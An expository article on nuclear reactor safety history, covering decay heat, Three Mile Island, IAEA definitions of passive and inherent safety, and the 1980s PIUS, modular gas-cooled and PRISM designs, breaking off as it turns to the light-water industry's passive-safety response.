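# The inherently safe reactors of the 1980s and the light-water industry's adoption of passive safety

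## Decay heat, and what passive and inherent safety mean

Light-water reactors, which make up most of the world's nuclear power fleet, use ordinary water both to carry heat away from the fuel and to keep the chain reaction going. In the 1980s, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a group of engineers argued that the industry should abandon this type for reactors whose fuel could not melt. Their candidates were PIUS, a Swedish design; small reactors cooled by helium gas; and PRISM, which used liquid sodium. The companies that sold light-water reactors responded by keeping their design and giving it emergency cooling that runs on gravity and evaporation instead of pumps, as in Westinghouse's AP1000.

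Engineers proposed a safer kind of reactor, but the industry made the existing kind safer instead. Part of the reason was the hazard from heat that nuclear fuel gives off after a reactor shuts down, along with what people meant when they called a reactor "passively" or "inherently" safe.

### Why shutting down is not enough

In a reactor core, uranium nuclei split when they absorb neutrons, and each split releases heat and more neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones, so the core needs a moderator, a material that slows them. In a light-water reactor, the water that cools the fuel is also the moderator. In a boiling water reactor, this water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel, and the steam goes to a turbine. A pressurized water reactor keeps the water liquid under high pressure and passes its heat to a second loop, where steam forms. Either way, about a third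 of the heat becomes electricity, so a core that produces 3,400 megawatts (MW) of heat yields roughly 1,100 MW of electricity.

The water that cools the fuel also slows the neutrons enough to sustain the chain reaction, so the reaction stops if the water boils away or drains out. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, can also stop it within seconds. But the fuel stays hot and continues to produce heat.

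Yoshida (2011), in *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat*, traces decay heat to the two fragments left when a uranium nucleus splits, which contain too many neutrons to be stable. They shed the excess through chains of radioactive decays, each of which releases energy. About 800 kinds of nuclei take part, with half-lives from moments to many years. Immediately after shutdown, decay heat is about 6.5% of the reactor's power before shutdown. It falls to a tenth of that level in eight hours and to a hundredth in four months. *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (2026) estimates the initial decay heat of a 3,000 MW core at 180 to 210 MW.

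A rough formula describes the decline:

$$\frac{P}{P_0} = 0.0622\,\left[\,t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\,\right]$$

Here P is the decay heat, P₀ the power before shutdown, t the time since shutdown and T the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. The lecture slides in Brigham Young University's *Nuclear Safety* provide what is needed to derive the formula. At a time t after a single fission, the fragments release energy at a rate of about 2.66 × t^-1.2 million electronvolts per second. A core that has run steadily for a time T holds fragments of every age from t to t + T, and integrating the rate over those ages gives the bracketed term multiplied by 5 × 2.66. Dividing by the roughly 200 million electronvolts released per fission gives the constant in front.

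With these inputs the constant is about 0.066, not 0.0622. Several versions of the formula are in circulation, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* notes that they differ only in this constant. It also says that the usual credit to the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner appears to rest on a mistaken reference.

In a 3,400 MW core that has run for a year, the bracket equals 0.163 one hour after shutdown, so the fuel still produces about 1% of full power, or 34 MW. After a day it produces 0.4%, or 15 MW. These figures are approximate, and other common estimates put the one-hour figure nearer 1.5%. For long-cooled fuel, the formula tends to overestimate decay heat. Pond and Matos (1996) applied it to spent fuel from research reactors in *Nuclear Mass Inventory, Photon Dose Rate and Thermal Decay Heat*, and expected its overestimates to stay within a factor of two of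 measured values.

Even so, the formula shows roughly how much heat must be removed. Over the first day, the decay heat adds up to less than nine minutes of full-power operation, but removing it by boiling alone would take nearly 800 tonnes of water.

### Loss of coolant and defence in depth

*Safe Nuclear Power*, a New Republic article that argued for replacing the light-water reactor at a time when US utilities had stopped ordering reactors, explains why this type of reactor is vulnerable to losing its cooling water. The fuel is a uranium ceramic that, like ovenware, is brittle and conducts heat poorly. For heat to flow out, the inside of the fuel has to be hotter than the melting point of the metal tube (the cladding) that holds it together. Flowing water keeps the tube cool. Without water, by the article's estimate, the tube reaches its melting point in less than a minute.

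Engineers call this a loss-of-coolant accident. The one-minute figure applies to a large pipe break, in which the water escapes almost at once. With a small leak, the operators can have an hour or more to act, but they have to recognise the leak.

Light-water plants have emergency systems for this case, and the Brigham Young slides describe a typical set. When pressure drops in the reactor's piping or rises in the surrounding building, high-pressure pumps force water into the core, but only in limited amounts. Low-pressure pumps can supply more water once the pressure in the reactor has fallen, so some plants have valves that open automatically to lower it. Sprays cool the containment, the strong building around the reactor. Diesel generators and batteries provide electricity if the plant loses outside power. The design targets for pressurized-water reactors include keeping the cladding below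 1,200 °C and limiting how much of it oxidises, because hot zirconium, the main metal in the cladding, reacts with steam to produce hydrogen and more heat.

Most of this equipment is active, meaning that it needs pumps, power or people. Because some of it may fail, designers rely on defence in depth: several independent barriers and backups, so that no single failure releases radioactivity. The cladding, the reactor vessel with its pipes, and the containment are barriers, and each important pump and valve has at least one spare.

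The New Republic's article raised two objections to the method. The first was that every added backup makes the plant more complicated, harder to run and more expensive. The second was that nobody can test the whole arrangement, because that would mean disabling the main safety systems of a real plant and watching whether the containment withstood a melting core. An aircraft maker, by contrast, can switch off an engine in flight. The second objection is fair but incomplete, because engineers can and do test the parts separately, and airliners also rely on combinations of backups that no one has tried in every order.

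### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island slowly lost its coolant. The World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*, an industry account, traces the start to a fairly minor fault in the second water loop, which let the reactor's own water heat up. The reactor shut itself down in about a second. A relief valve then failed to close, and water drained out through it while the fuel continued to produce decay heat.

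The operators had no instrument that showed the water level in the core. They judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's piping, and that level was high. They also had no clear signal that the valve was open. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, they therefore assumed the core was under water and reduced the flow of coolant through it. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, adds that the main pumps began to vibrate badly as the pressure fell and more of the water turned to steam, and that the operators, still unaware of the leak, switched them off. About half the fuel melted before they restored the flow. The colder water then shattered some of the hot rods, and all of the fuel was damaged.

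Very little radioactivity reached the public. The NRC describes the releases as small, with no detectable effect on the health of workers or neighbours.

Both sides in the later dispute could cite this accident. Half the core melted in a plant with ample backup equipment because the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut the cooling themselves, which supported the case for a reactor whose safety does not depend on anyone's understanding. But the containment worked, so a defender of the light-water reactor could reasonably conclude that defence in depth had succeeded at its last barrier, and that the remedy was better instruments, better training and cooling that operators would find harder to override.

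### Active, passive and inherent

By the late 1980s designers were using "passive" and "inherent" to mean very different things. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, called a meeting on the problem in Västerås, Sweden, in 1988. The meeting's chairman worked for ABB Atom, the company behind PIUS. The meeting led to the IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), which bases its definitions on what a safety function needs from outside.

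An active system needs an external input such as electricity or an operator's command. A typical example is a pump powered by a diesel generator. A passive system relies on natural laws, the properties of materials or stored energy. An example is a tank above the reactor whose water runs down into the core by gravity. The IAEA allowed a passive system to use an active part in a very limited way to start, so the tank still counts as passive if a valve must first open.

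A reactor has an inherent safety characteristic when its designer has removed a hazard through the choice of materials or basic concept, so that no system, active or passive, has to respond to it. The IAEA's example is a plant that contains nothing combustible and so cannot have a fire, whatever else goes wrong.

The drafters had considered a simpler test for passivity, "no moving parts", but it was hard to apply to devices such as the check valve, a one-way flap that the flow itself pushes open. Some members of the group doubted that check valves were reliable enough to be called passive. The others prevailed, holding that the word should describe how a device works, not how reliable it is. The group instead used moving parts and moving fluids to distinguish grades of passivity.

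| IAEA grade | What it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | No moving fluid, no moving parts, no outside signal or power | Fuel cladding; cooling by conduction and radiation alone |
| B | Moving fluid | Water or air that circulates naturally and takes decay heat to a pool |
| C | Moving fluid and moving parts | Pressurized tanks that empty into the reactor through check valves |
| D | As C, plus an outside signal to start | Gravity-fed cooling that begins when battery-powered valves open |

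In grade D, the energy that starts the cooling must come from a store such as a battery or compressed gas, the valves may act only once, and the design may not rely on a person to start it. These conditions cover only how the cooling starts, so they would not by themselves prevent operators from reducing it afterwards, as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

The grades do not rank devices by safety. The IAEA warned that a passive device can still break, jam or be sabotaged, and that a feature in a lower grade may be just as desirable as one in a higher grade. Enthusiasts for passive safety also tended to overlook that operators can adjust active systems, which may matter a good deal once an accident takes an unexpected turn.

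The IAEA was even stricter about the term "inherently safe." A plant would qualify only if its designers had eliminated every inherent hazard, including the fission products and their decay heat, which appeared impossible at practical sizes. The agency therefore advised against applying the term to a whole reactor. It also wanted definitions to pass a "sanity test": nobody should have been able to describe Three Mile Island or Chernobyl as inherently safe using the information available before the accidents.

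The New Republic's article had called entire reactors "inherently safe" and treated "passively safe" as a synonym, which the IAEA advised against. The reactors it favoured were small and used fuel that could withstand very high temperatures, so the fuel could never get hot enough to fail. In the IAEA's terms, decay heat remains a hazard in such a reactor, and cooling by conduction and radiation alone is passive, of grade A. But the dispute over the word obscures a real difference in engineering. A gravity tank is added to a reactor that would melt without it, whereas the small reactor is protected by the size of its core and the material of its fuel, with no added system. The advocates of replacement meant "inherent" in this looser sense, and a light-water reactor of the usual size could not be protected from decay heat in this way.

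The grace period is how long a plant stays safe after an accident without human action. The claimed grace period for the AP1000 is 72 hours. The IAEA preferred the term to "walkaway safe", which has no time limit and suggests that the staff may leave.

### Core damage frequency

Regulators and vendors often use a single number, core damage frequency, to compare designs that protect their fuel in such different ways. It is the calculated chance that a reactor's fuel suffers severe damage in a year of operation. At a value of one in 10,000, a fleet of 400 such reactors would average about one damaged core every 25 years.

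Analysts estimate how often core damage will occur by adding up the frequencies of many sequences of failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, that each of its two diesel generators fails to start one time in 50, and that one time in ten nobody restores power before the fuel overheats. If the diesels fail independently, multiplying these chances gives two core-damage events per million years. Now suppose that a tenth of diesel failures have a cause that disables both machines, such as a bad batch of starter batteries. The result rises about sixfold, to about 12 per million years.

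The method is good at finding weak points. In the example it identifies the batteries, and a designer can use it to estimate how much a third generator or a gravity-fed tank would help. It is much less reliable for predicting how often cores will melt, because analysts can count only the sequences they think of and have to put a probability on people misreading their instruments. The New Republic's article said that hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of such calculations had produced little agreement. The IAEA avoided numerical criteria in its own definitions, on the ground that such criteria depend on the assumptions and computer programs behind them.

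Operating experience cannot confirm the core damage rates calculated for the best designs. If 100 reactors ran for 40 years without a melted core, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 1,300 per reactor-year. Confirming a calculated rate of one in ten million would take about 30 million reactor-years without a melted core. The rate also doesn't measure how much radioactivity escapes. Three Mile Island counts fully as core damage, although almost none of the radioactivity reached the public.

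The advocates of small reactors proposed to avoid the probability calculation. The New Republic's article argued that, because the fuel was supposed to survive the worst accident intact, a regulator could license the design much as aviation authorities license aircraft, by analysis together with a trial. Engineers would build one reactor, disable its cooling and see whether the fuel stayed intact. A light-water reactor could not be tested this way. Such a trial would cover only the failures the engineers chose to stage, on a new plant in good condition, but it would replace much of the argument about probabilities with a measurement.

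## The proposed replacements: PIUS, the modular gas-cooled reactor and PRISM

### The case for a different reactor

In October 1981 the Institute for Energy Analysis, a research group in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, began a two-year study of whether more forgiving reactors could revive nuclear power in the United States. Alvin Weinberg, the study's lead author, had directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory while the light-water reactor took over the market. In *The Second Nuclear Era*, Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues (1984) estimated that changes since Three Mile Island had cut the chance of a core melt to between a third and a sixth of its earlier value. They did not claim that existing plants were dangerous, and they expected improved light-water reactors to pose very low risks even if the world had several times as many.

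They worried about how those reactors achieved their safety. The reactors descend from submarine reactors, which had to be compact, and a large pressurized water reactor produces about 100 kilowatts (kW) of heat per litre of core. That leaves little material to absorb heat if cooling stops. In a plant that delivers 1,000 MW of electricity (MWe), the water would warm by about 30 °C a minute even after the control rods had ended the chain reaction. Most backup systems therefore have to act within minutes, and their adequacy was easy to question and hard to prove. The 1972 federal hearings on emergency core cooling stretched over 23 months and filled 22,000 pages.

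Some of the people who ran the plants had similar complaints. In a survey cited by Weinberg and colleagues, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US utilities' joint research body, interviewed 57 managers, operators and maintenance staff at 11 utilities. They considered their reactors safe, but thought that plants of 1,200 to 1,300 MWe were too large and reacted too quickly to disturbances, and that adding safety systems on top of one another might often make a plant less safe.

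Weinberg and colleagues openly based the study on the assumption that burdensome regulation, rising costs and public hostility all ultimately came from concern about the radioactivity in the core, so all three should ease if an accident like Three Mile Island became practically impossible. Their own account of costs gives some reason to doubt this. They attributed most of the rise in construction costs to poor labour productivity, high interest rates and drawn-out schedules, and they noted that electricity demand was growing at about 2% a year instead of the historical 7%. A safer core would not lower interest rates or create demand. They still recommended that government and private funders build a prototype of about 100 MWe for about $500 million.

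Kåre Hannerz, an engineer at the Swedish reactor company ASEA-Atom (later ABB Atom), had reached a similar conclusion. In *Towards intrinsically safe light-water reactors* (1983), he argued that the industry's response to safety concerns had produced complicated, expensive plants without winning the public's confidence. He objected to engineered safety systems because they can fail, and to reliance on operators because they make mistakes. In *Pressurized Water Reactor Inherent Core Protection by Primary System Thermohydraulics*, Babala and Hannerz (1985) added that the instruments, cables, relays and other active parts are spread through much of the plant, so designers have to protect all those areas against earthquakes and other damage.

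Lawrence Lidsky, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the most sweeping case. He had written the 1987 New Republic article, and he developed its objection that nobody can test the backups as a whole in a later lecture, *Nuclear Power in a World With Options* (Lidsky, 1991). Even with perfect figures for every part and a complete list of failure sequences, he argued, engineers would have to melt the core repeatedly under different conditions to test every sequence. He regarded Three Mile Island as one such test. The containment held, but the accident tested only one of a great many sequences, and the result did not reassure the public.

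He also argued that adding backups eventually stops helping. A Boeing 747 with eleven engines might in principle be less likely to lose all its power, but the extra complexity would probably make it more likely to fail. Lidsky accepted defence in depth for cars and ordinary aircraft, but argued that the public demanded a lower risk from nuclear power than the method could deliver in a light-water reactor. He conceded that this demand might not be rational, but thought it had to be met because in a democracy "the public is, by definition, correct."

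Lidsky did not say where this limit on risk lay, and one design that Weinberg and colleagues reviewed suggests that the industry had not yet reached it. The engineers of Sizewell B, a British pressurized water reactor, had calculated a chance of core melt about a hundred times lower than that of a typical US plant, at a capital cost roughly 20% higher. Lidsky could answer that the public had stopped believing calculated probabilities of this kind. The disagreement was therefore partly about engineering and partly about what evidence would persuade non-engineers.

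### Licensing by test

Lidsky's alternative, licensing a reactor by staging its worst accident, works only if one accident is clearly the worst. He set two conditions. The chain reaction must stop by itself before the fuel reaches a damaging temperature, even with every control rod withdrawn. Decay heat must then escape by conduction and radiation alone, fast enough to keep the hottest fuel below its failure point.

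In a reactor that meets both conditions, the worst case for fuel temperature is withdrawing all the control rods and losing all the coolant. A light-water reactor has no single worst case, because the outcome depends on which backups fail, the order in which they fail and what the operators do.

Lidsky also expected testing to lead to standard designs, which Congress wanted. Because preparing a prototype for testing costs money, vendors would settle on a few basic models without a committee to choose them. Small reactors suited the scheme because a full-sized prototype would be affordable and a factory could make copies of it once it passed.

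The reasoning is weak in that it covers only accidents that damage fuel by overheating it. Graphite, which makes up most of the core in the reactor Lidsky favoured, can burn, and steam can corrode it. Weinberg and colleagues warned that an earthquake, an explosion or an attack might break such a reactor open and let irradiated fuel burn in air. Nobody proposed testing such an accident on a commercial prototype, so regulators would still have had to judge these rarer cases by analysis.

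### PIUS

PIUS stands for Process Inherent Ultimate Safety. ASEA-Atom began work on it in 1979, when Swedish politics had stopped new orders for reactors. The company wanted a plant that would protect its core for at least a week after any equipment failure, operator error or act of sabotage, without active equipment or human help. The plant also had to be able to run again afterwards. Of the three replacements, PIUS differs least from established technology. It is a pressurized water reactor with ordinary fuel rods, but its water is arranged in an unusual way.

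Reisch (2007), in *Unusual Concepts of Nuclear Power Reactors*, explains the idea with a simple apparatus. A vertical pipe with a heat source at the bottom stands, open at both ends, in a pool of cold water. The water in the pipe warms and rises, and pool water flows in below to replace it. If a pump returns the hot water from the top of the pipe to the bottom at the right rate, no water flows between the loop and the pool, although both ends of the pipe remain open. A heat exchanger in the loop can then extract useful heat. Enclosing the pool in a strong vessel and pressurizing it allows the water in the loop to get hot enough to make steam for a turbine.

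In PIUS, water heated by the core rises through a tall pipe above it, called the riser. The pool contains a high concentration of boron, which absorbs neutrons, and the water in the loop contains much less. Each open end has a density lock, a bundle of narrow vertical tubes in which hot water rests on top of colder, denser water. The tubes damp the turbulence that would otherwise mix the two layers.

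What keeps the pool out is a balance of pressures. A column of cold water weighs more than an equally tall column of hot water, so the pool pushes inward at the lower lock. The pumps drive water up through the core and riser, and the friction of that flow produces a pressure difference between bottom and top. The boundary in the locks stays still when the two effects are equal:

$$\Delta p_{\text{friction}} = (\rho_{\text{pool}} - \rho_{\text{hot}})\,g\,h$$

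Here Δp is the pressure drop through the core and riser, ρ the density of the water, g the acceleration of gravity and h the height between the locks. In the early version that Weinberg and colleagues studied, the hot column was about 30 metres high and held water at 270 °C, against 50 °C in the pool. The densities differ by about 220 kilograms per cubic metre, which gives a pressure drop of a little over 0.6 atmospheres. Weinberg and colleagues put it at about half an atmosphere. Thermometers in the locks track the boundary, and a controller adjusts the pump speed to hold it in place.

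If the plant loses all electric power, the pumps stop and the friction disappears. The heavier pool water then pushes up through the lower lock into the core, where its boron ends the chain reaction, while hot water leaves through the upper lock. The same circulation carries decay heat into the pool for as long as the fuel produces it. No instrument has to detect the loss of power, and no valve has to open. Under the IAEA's definitions, this protection is grade B because only the fluid moves.

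Pedersen, in *Le principe de la sûreté intrinsèque*, describes the 640 MWe version of PIUS that ABB Atom adopted as standard after a redesign in 1987. Coolers in the pool pass its heat to water that circulates naturally through four dry cooling towers, one at each corner of the building, and the pool does not boil even if one of the four circuits fails. If all four fail, the pool can cool the core for a week by absorbing heat and then evaporating. This claim agrees with the rough decay-heat formula, by which a 2,000 MW core would release enough heat in a week to bring the pool to the boil and evaporate about 1,600 tonnes of its water at atmospheric pressure. The vessel holds about 3,300 cubic metres.

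PIUS depends on water staying in its pool. Time's *A Chernobyl-Proof Reactor?* noted that an earthquake that emptied such a pool could still lead to a meltdown. To guard against losing the water, ABB Atom designed a concrete vessel with walls about 7 metres thick, held in compression by steel cables. The vessel has a steel lining and a second steel layer about a metre inside the concrete. Every pipe enters above the upper lock, so a broken pipe cannot drain the pool.

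Operators also worried that the arrangement protecting the core might shut the reactor down when nothing serious was wrong. A brief dip in pump speed could let boron into the loop, and the plant would lose output until the operators had diluted the water again. Weinberg and colleagues found that a surprising number of factors affected the position of the boundary, and they were not sure the designers' computer model of it was valid.

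The designers answered that the locks contain a reserve of water from the loop. Pedersen explains that this water sits above the boundary in each lock and must move out of the way before any pool water can enter. Hannerz, Nilsson and colleagues (1990) reported, from simulations and a test loop, that PIUS could lose pump power for more than half a second without any boron reaching the loop, which met a Scandinavian requirement for disturbances on the electricity grid. They concluded that the risk of unwanted shutdowns was very small. Half a second covers a brief grid disturbance but not a pump breakdown, after which the reactor is supposed to stop. Only a working plant could show how often that would happen over years of operation. But an unwanted shutdown costs the owner money and does not endanger the fuel, so the objection concerned PIUS's commercial appeal more than its safety.

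Weinberg and colleagues also listed the cost of the concrete vessel and the difficulty of repairing machinery under deep water as drawbacks. The 1987 redesign solved much of the repair problem by moving the steam generators and main pumps outside the vessel.

### The modular gas-cooled reactor

The modular gas-cooled reactor departs much further from light-water practice. Helium carries the heat, graphite slows the neutrons, and the fuel tolerates very high temperatures. Each fuel particle starts as a kernel of uranium compound about half a millimetre across. The manufacturer coats the kernel with porous carbon, which leaves room for the gases that fission produces, then with dense carbon, silicon carbide and more dense carbon. The finished particle is about a millimetre wide. German designers packed the particles into graphite balls the size of billiard balls, with 10,000 to 20,000 in each.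 The American design puts the particles in rods inside hexagonal graphite blocks.

According to Lidsky, the coatings retain practically all the fission products up to about 1,800 °C, and large numbers of coatings fail only well above 2,000 °C. The designers left a margin below these temperatures by giving the core a size and shape that, according to Time, would limit it to 2,900 °F (about 1,600 °C) in an accident. The margin was not fully established. *Nuclear Power* (1992), a National Research Council report comparing advanced reactors, notes that the tests with almost no failures below 1,800 °C had heated the fuel steadily, and that longer exposure needed more study.

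Mears and Goodjohn, of the US utility-sponsored organisation Gas-Cooled Reactor Associates, explain in *The status of high-temperature gas-cooled reactor development and design* what would happen if the American version lost power. The circulators stop blowing helium through the core, and the core warms. The rising temperature weakens the chain reaction until only decay heat remains. That heat spreads outward through the graphite to the steel vessel, which radiates it to panels on the walls of the underground enclosure. Outside air constantly enters ducts behind the panels, warms, rises and leaves through a stack, so nobody has to switch the airflow on.

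If the air ducts also failed, heat would pass into the surrounding ground. Mears and Goodjohn report calculations in which the fuel then became only slightly hotter, although the plant might be damaged. This cooling works even if the helium escapes from the reactor. Lanning (1989), in *Modularized High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Systems*, says the fuel should survive a loss of flow, a loss of helium pressure and a failure to shut the reactor down, even if all three happen together. He adds that this protection is the main reason for building the reactor in small modules.

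A simplified calculation shows why size matters so much. Treat the core as a solid cylinder that produces heat evenly and loses it only through its side. Once temperatures settle, the difference between centre and edge is

$$\Delta T = \frac{Q'}{4\pi k}$$

where Q′ is the decay heat per metre of height and k the thermal conductivity of the core. An early modular design had an output of 250 MW of heat at 3 kW per litre, in a core about 3 metres across, which implies a height of about 12 metres. A day after shutdown its decay heat is about 1 MW, or 85 kW per metre. With a conductivity of 15 watts per metre per degree, a plausible value for a bed of hot graphite balls, the centre would be about 450 °C hotter than the edge. Graphite can stand that easily.

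The 3,400 MW light-water core of the previous section is only about 3.7 metres tall, so it would still produce about 4 MW per metre a day after shutdown. Even if it conducted heat as well as the graphite does, the formula gives a temperature difference of more than 20,000 °C, so the fuel would melt long before conduction could carry the heat away. A fuller calculation would include the large amount of heat that graphite stores during the first day and the rate at which the vessel wall can shed the heat that reaches it, but the conclusion is the same. Lidsky put the limit for a module at 200 to 250 MW of heat, less than a tenth of the output of a large light-water reactor.

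The American designers raised the limit to 350 MW by making the core a ring. They filled the middle with fuel-free graphite, so all of the decay heat is produced closer to the wall. For a commercial-size plant, they planned four such reactors side by side.

Critics of the American modular gas-cooled reactor focused on its lack of a conventional containment building of the kind that had held at Three Mile Island. Its designers regarded the coating on each fuel particle as a tiny containment. The US Department of Energy, which paid for much of the work, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the risk to the public could not be meaningfully reduced any further at reasonable cost. Mears and Goodjohn supported this with calculations for extreme accidents, including unlimited air or water entering the core and a massive break in the vessel with all cooling lost. In every case, they calculated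 that doses at the site boundary, 425 metres away, would be too low to require protective action. They concluded that such a plant would need no warning sirens or evacuation drills.

The department weakened its case by planning a containment for a military version of the same reactor, which would make material for nuclear weapons. According to the National Research Council's report, the department explained that the military project could not wait for the research meant to prove the commercial design's assumptions, and that its core would use different fuel. The explanation was reasonable, but in giving it the department conceded that the argument against a containment depended on fuel whose performance it had yet to verify. The coatings would also have to be good in every batch over decades of manufacture, and a test of one reactor shows only how well the factory made that reactor's fuel.

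### PRISM

General Electric designed PRISM, the Power Reactor Innovative Small Module, for the Department of Energy. It is a fast reactor, which means it has no moderator to slow its neutrons. Its coolant is liquid sodium, a metal that conducts heat very well and boils at about 880 °C at ordinary pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Preapplication Safety Evaluation Report for the Power Reactor Innovative Small Module (PRISM)* gives the temperature of the sodium leaving the core as 485 °C. The sodium therefore stays liquid without high pressure, and it would not flash into vapour in a leak, as hot pressurized water does when a pipe bursts.

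The core sits near the bottom of a deep pool of sodium in a steel vessel. A second steel vessel surrounds the first with a gap of about 15 centimetres, so if the inner vessel leaks, the sodium fills the gap and the core remains covered. All pipes and instruments enter through the lid.

PRISM's electromagnetic pumps, which push sodium through the core, have no heavy rotor whose momentum would keep the sodium flowing when power fails. By themselves, they would stop pumping at once. The designers therefore gave each of the four pumps a rotating machine that stores energy and feeds it back to the pump, so the flow dies away gradually. Control rods should then stop the chain reaction, and any one of the six is enough.

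If none of them moves, the sodium and the core become hotter. The fuel, its supporting structure and the control-rod shafts all expand. This spreads out the fuel, so more neutrons escape, and the longer shafts push the rods slightly further into the core. The power falls until the reactor settles at a low level. PRISM's fuel, an alloy of uranium, plutonium and zirconium, makes this work better than ceramic would. As the power drops, the fuel cools towards the temperature of the sodium, which tends to revive the chain reaction. This effect is weak in PRISM because metal conducts heat so well that the fuel starts only a little hotter than the sodium.

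Decay heat then passes from the sodium pool to the inner vessel, radiates across the gap to the outer vessel, and leaves in the air that rises around it. As in the gas-cooled reactor, the air flows continuously by natural draught.

Two properties of sodium count against the design. The first is that hot sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, yet the plant has to use the sodium's heat to boil water. PRISM's designers put a second sodium loop between the reactor and the steam generator, so that water from a leaking steam tube would reach only non-radioactive sodium. They also added leak detectors, a system to isolate the steam generator and relieve the pressure, and guard pipes around the second loop's piping. General Electric expected less than one steam generator failure in the 60-year life of a plant with nine reactors. These measures separate a sodium fire from the core but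 do not make one impossible, so in the IAEA's terms PRISM is not inherently safe against fire.

The second problem is that, unlike in a light-water reactor, boiling in the middle of PRISM's core would speed up the chain reaction. Neutrons that no longer collide with sodium stay faster and cause the plutonium to release more neutrons. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. The designers' main reply was that the sodium should never come near boiling. They fitted mechanical stops that limit how far a control rod can withdraw, and so how much a faulty control system could raise the power. They also added three gas expansion modules, which are closed tubes at the edge of the core. Pump pressure normally keeps sodium in the tubes. When the pumps stop, trapped gas pushes the sodium out and more neutrons escape. Together the modules subtract about 69 cents of reactivity, where one dollar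 separates a controllable chain reaction from a runaway one.

The National Research Council's report describes a proposal for a more thorough remedy, a wider, flatter core from which enough neutrons would escape to remove the positive coefficient altogether. But the vessel would then be too wide to travel by rail, and builders would have to assemble it on site. Inherent safety here conflicted with factory production, which was one of the main economic arguments for small reactors.

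In 1990, after the regulator's first comments, General Electric also added a separate shutdown device and a steel containment dome to PRISM. The reactor still needed no pumps or diesel generators to protect its fuel from decay heat, but its design now included backups of the kind Lidsky had hoped to avoid.

General Electric planned something close to his licensing by test. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the reactor was small enough to make a full-scale safety test of a prototype practical, and the company intended to use the results, together with analysis, to support design certification.

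### Three different kinds of protection

The table compares the designs, using outputs the vendors gave the National Academies panel. Mears and Goodjohn give slightly rounder figures for the gas-cooled reactor.

| | PIUS | Modular gas-cooled reactor (US design) | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per reactor | 640 MWe | 134 MWe | 155 MWe |
| Reactors per plant | 1 | 4 | 3, 6 or 9 |
| Output per plant | 640 MWe | 536 MWe | 465 to 1,395 MWe |
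| Heat per litre of core | 72 kW | About 3 kW in the early 250 MW design | A few hundred kW, typical of sodium-cooled fast reactors |
| Grace period after a total loss of power | No fixed limit with natural air cooling of the pool; one week without it | No fixed limit; heat goes to air, or to the ground if the ducts fail | No fixed limit while air can flow around the vessel |

Only the gas-cooled reactor has a low power density, although people often described all of these reactors as small and gentle. PIUS comes fairly close to the power density of an ordinary pressurized water reactor, which is about 100 kW per litre, and PRISM exceeds it. PIUS protects its fuel with a large amount of water next to it, while PRISM depends on a coolant that stays far below its boiling point and a core that expands when it heats up.

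The advocates disagreed about which design to back. Weinberg and colleagues chose PIUS as their reference design because it could draw on experience with pressurized water reactors and seemed the most resistant to sabotage and war. They liked the gas-cooled reactor but had doubts about its cost and its ability to withstand an attack. They gave sodium-cooled reactors little attention because plutonium fuel would limit where they could operate. Lidsky told Time that only the gas-cooled reactor was truly disaster-proof. A utility or government that accepted the case for replacement would still have had to choose among very different machines, each needing its own prototype, fuel supply and licensing rules.

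### The claim of lower cost

In The Christian Science Monitor's *Reactor Design Aims for Safety*, Lidsky said that the industry had taken a cheap reactor and tried to make it safe, while he proposed to take a safe one "and make it cheap." He had written in The New Republic that inherently safe plants could produce electricity at less than half the cost of current reactors, and for less than a modern coal plant.

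Proponents reasoned that a reactor which protects its own fuel needs fewer expensive safety systems, and that factory workers could make identical modules more cheaply with practice, as aircraft makers and Japanese shipyards had done. Mears and Goodjohn added that builders could use ordinary commercial standards for the turbines and everything else outside the reactor area. A utility could also add one module at a time, so it would have less money at risk if demand fell short. However, four small reactors need four sets of instruments and controls, and nobody had yet built the factory. PIUS would not come in small modules, but Pedersen reported a detailed estimate that put its capital cost per kilowatt well below that of ABB Atom's own 700 MWe boiling water reactor.

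Lidsky was comparing costs with those of plants then nearing completion, and he named Shoreham and Seabrook, two of the most troubled projects in the country. Weinberg and colleagues had found that the reactors due in the 1980s ranged from about $1,100 per kilowatt to $3,500 or more in 1983 dollars. A saving of half would have been much harder to achieve against the cheaper plants in that range.

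A buyer in the 1990s would have compared the replacements with new light-water designs. The National Research Council's report includes vendors' estimates for both, although none of these plants existed and the companies used different methods. Leaving out interest during construction, General Atomics estimated $2,000 per kilowatt for the gas-cooled reactor, in 1988 dollars, and ABB Atom $1,400 for PIUS. General Electric's range for PRISM was $1,000 to $1,375. Westinghouse and General Electric expected their light-water reactors with passive cooling to cost between $1,200 and $1,500. On these estimates, the gas-cooled reactor would have cost at least a third more to build than the new light-water designs, although Lidsky had promised it at half the price. General Atomics later revised its design to get more power from each module, which improved the figures.

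## The light-water response: AP600, AP1000, SBWR and ESBWR

### What the utilities asked for

The new light-water designs in that cost comparison came out of a programme that EPRI launched in 1983. Taylor, Stahlkopf and DeVine, three EPRI managers, explain in *Advanced light-water reactor development in the United States* (1989) that utilities feared having no improved reactor to order when they needed new capacity in the late 1990s. A committee of utility executives steered the work, and EPRI consulted the NRC early to smooth licensing. The main product was to be an "evolutionary" plant of about 1,200 MWe, with largely conventional emergency cooling but simpler systems, wider margins and a better control room.

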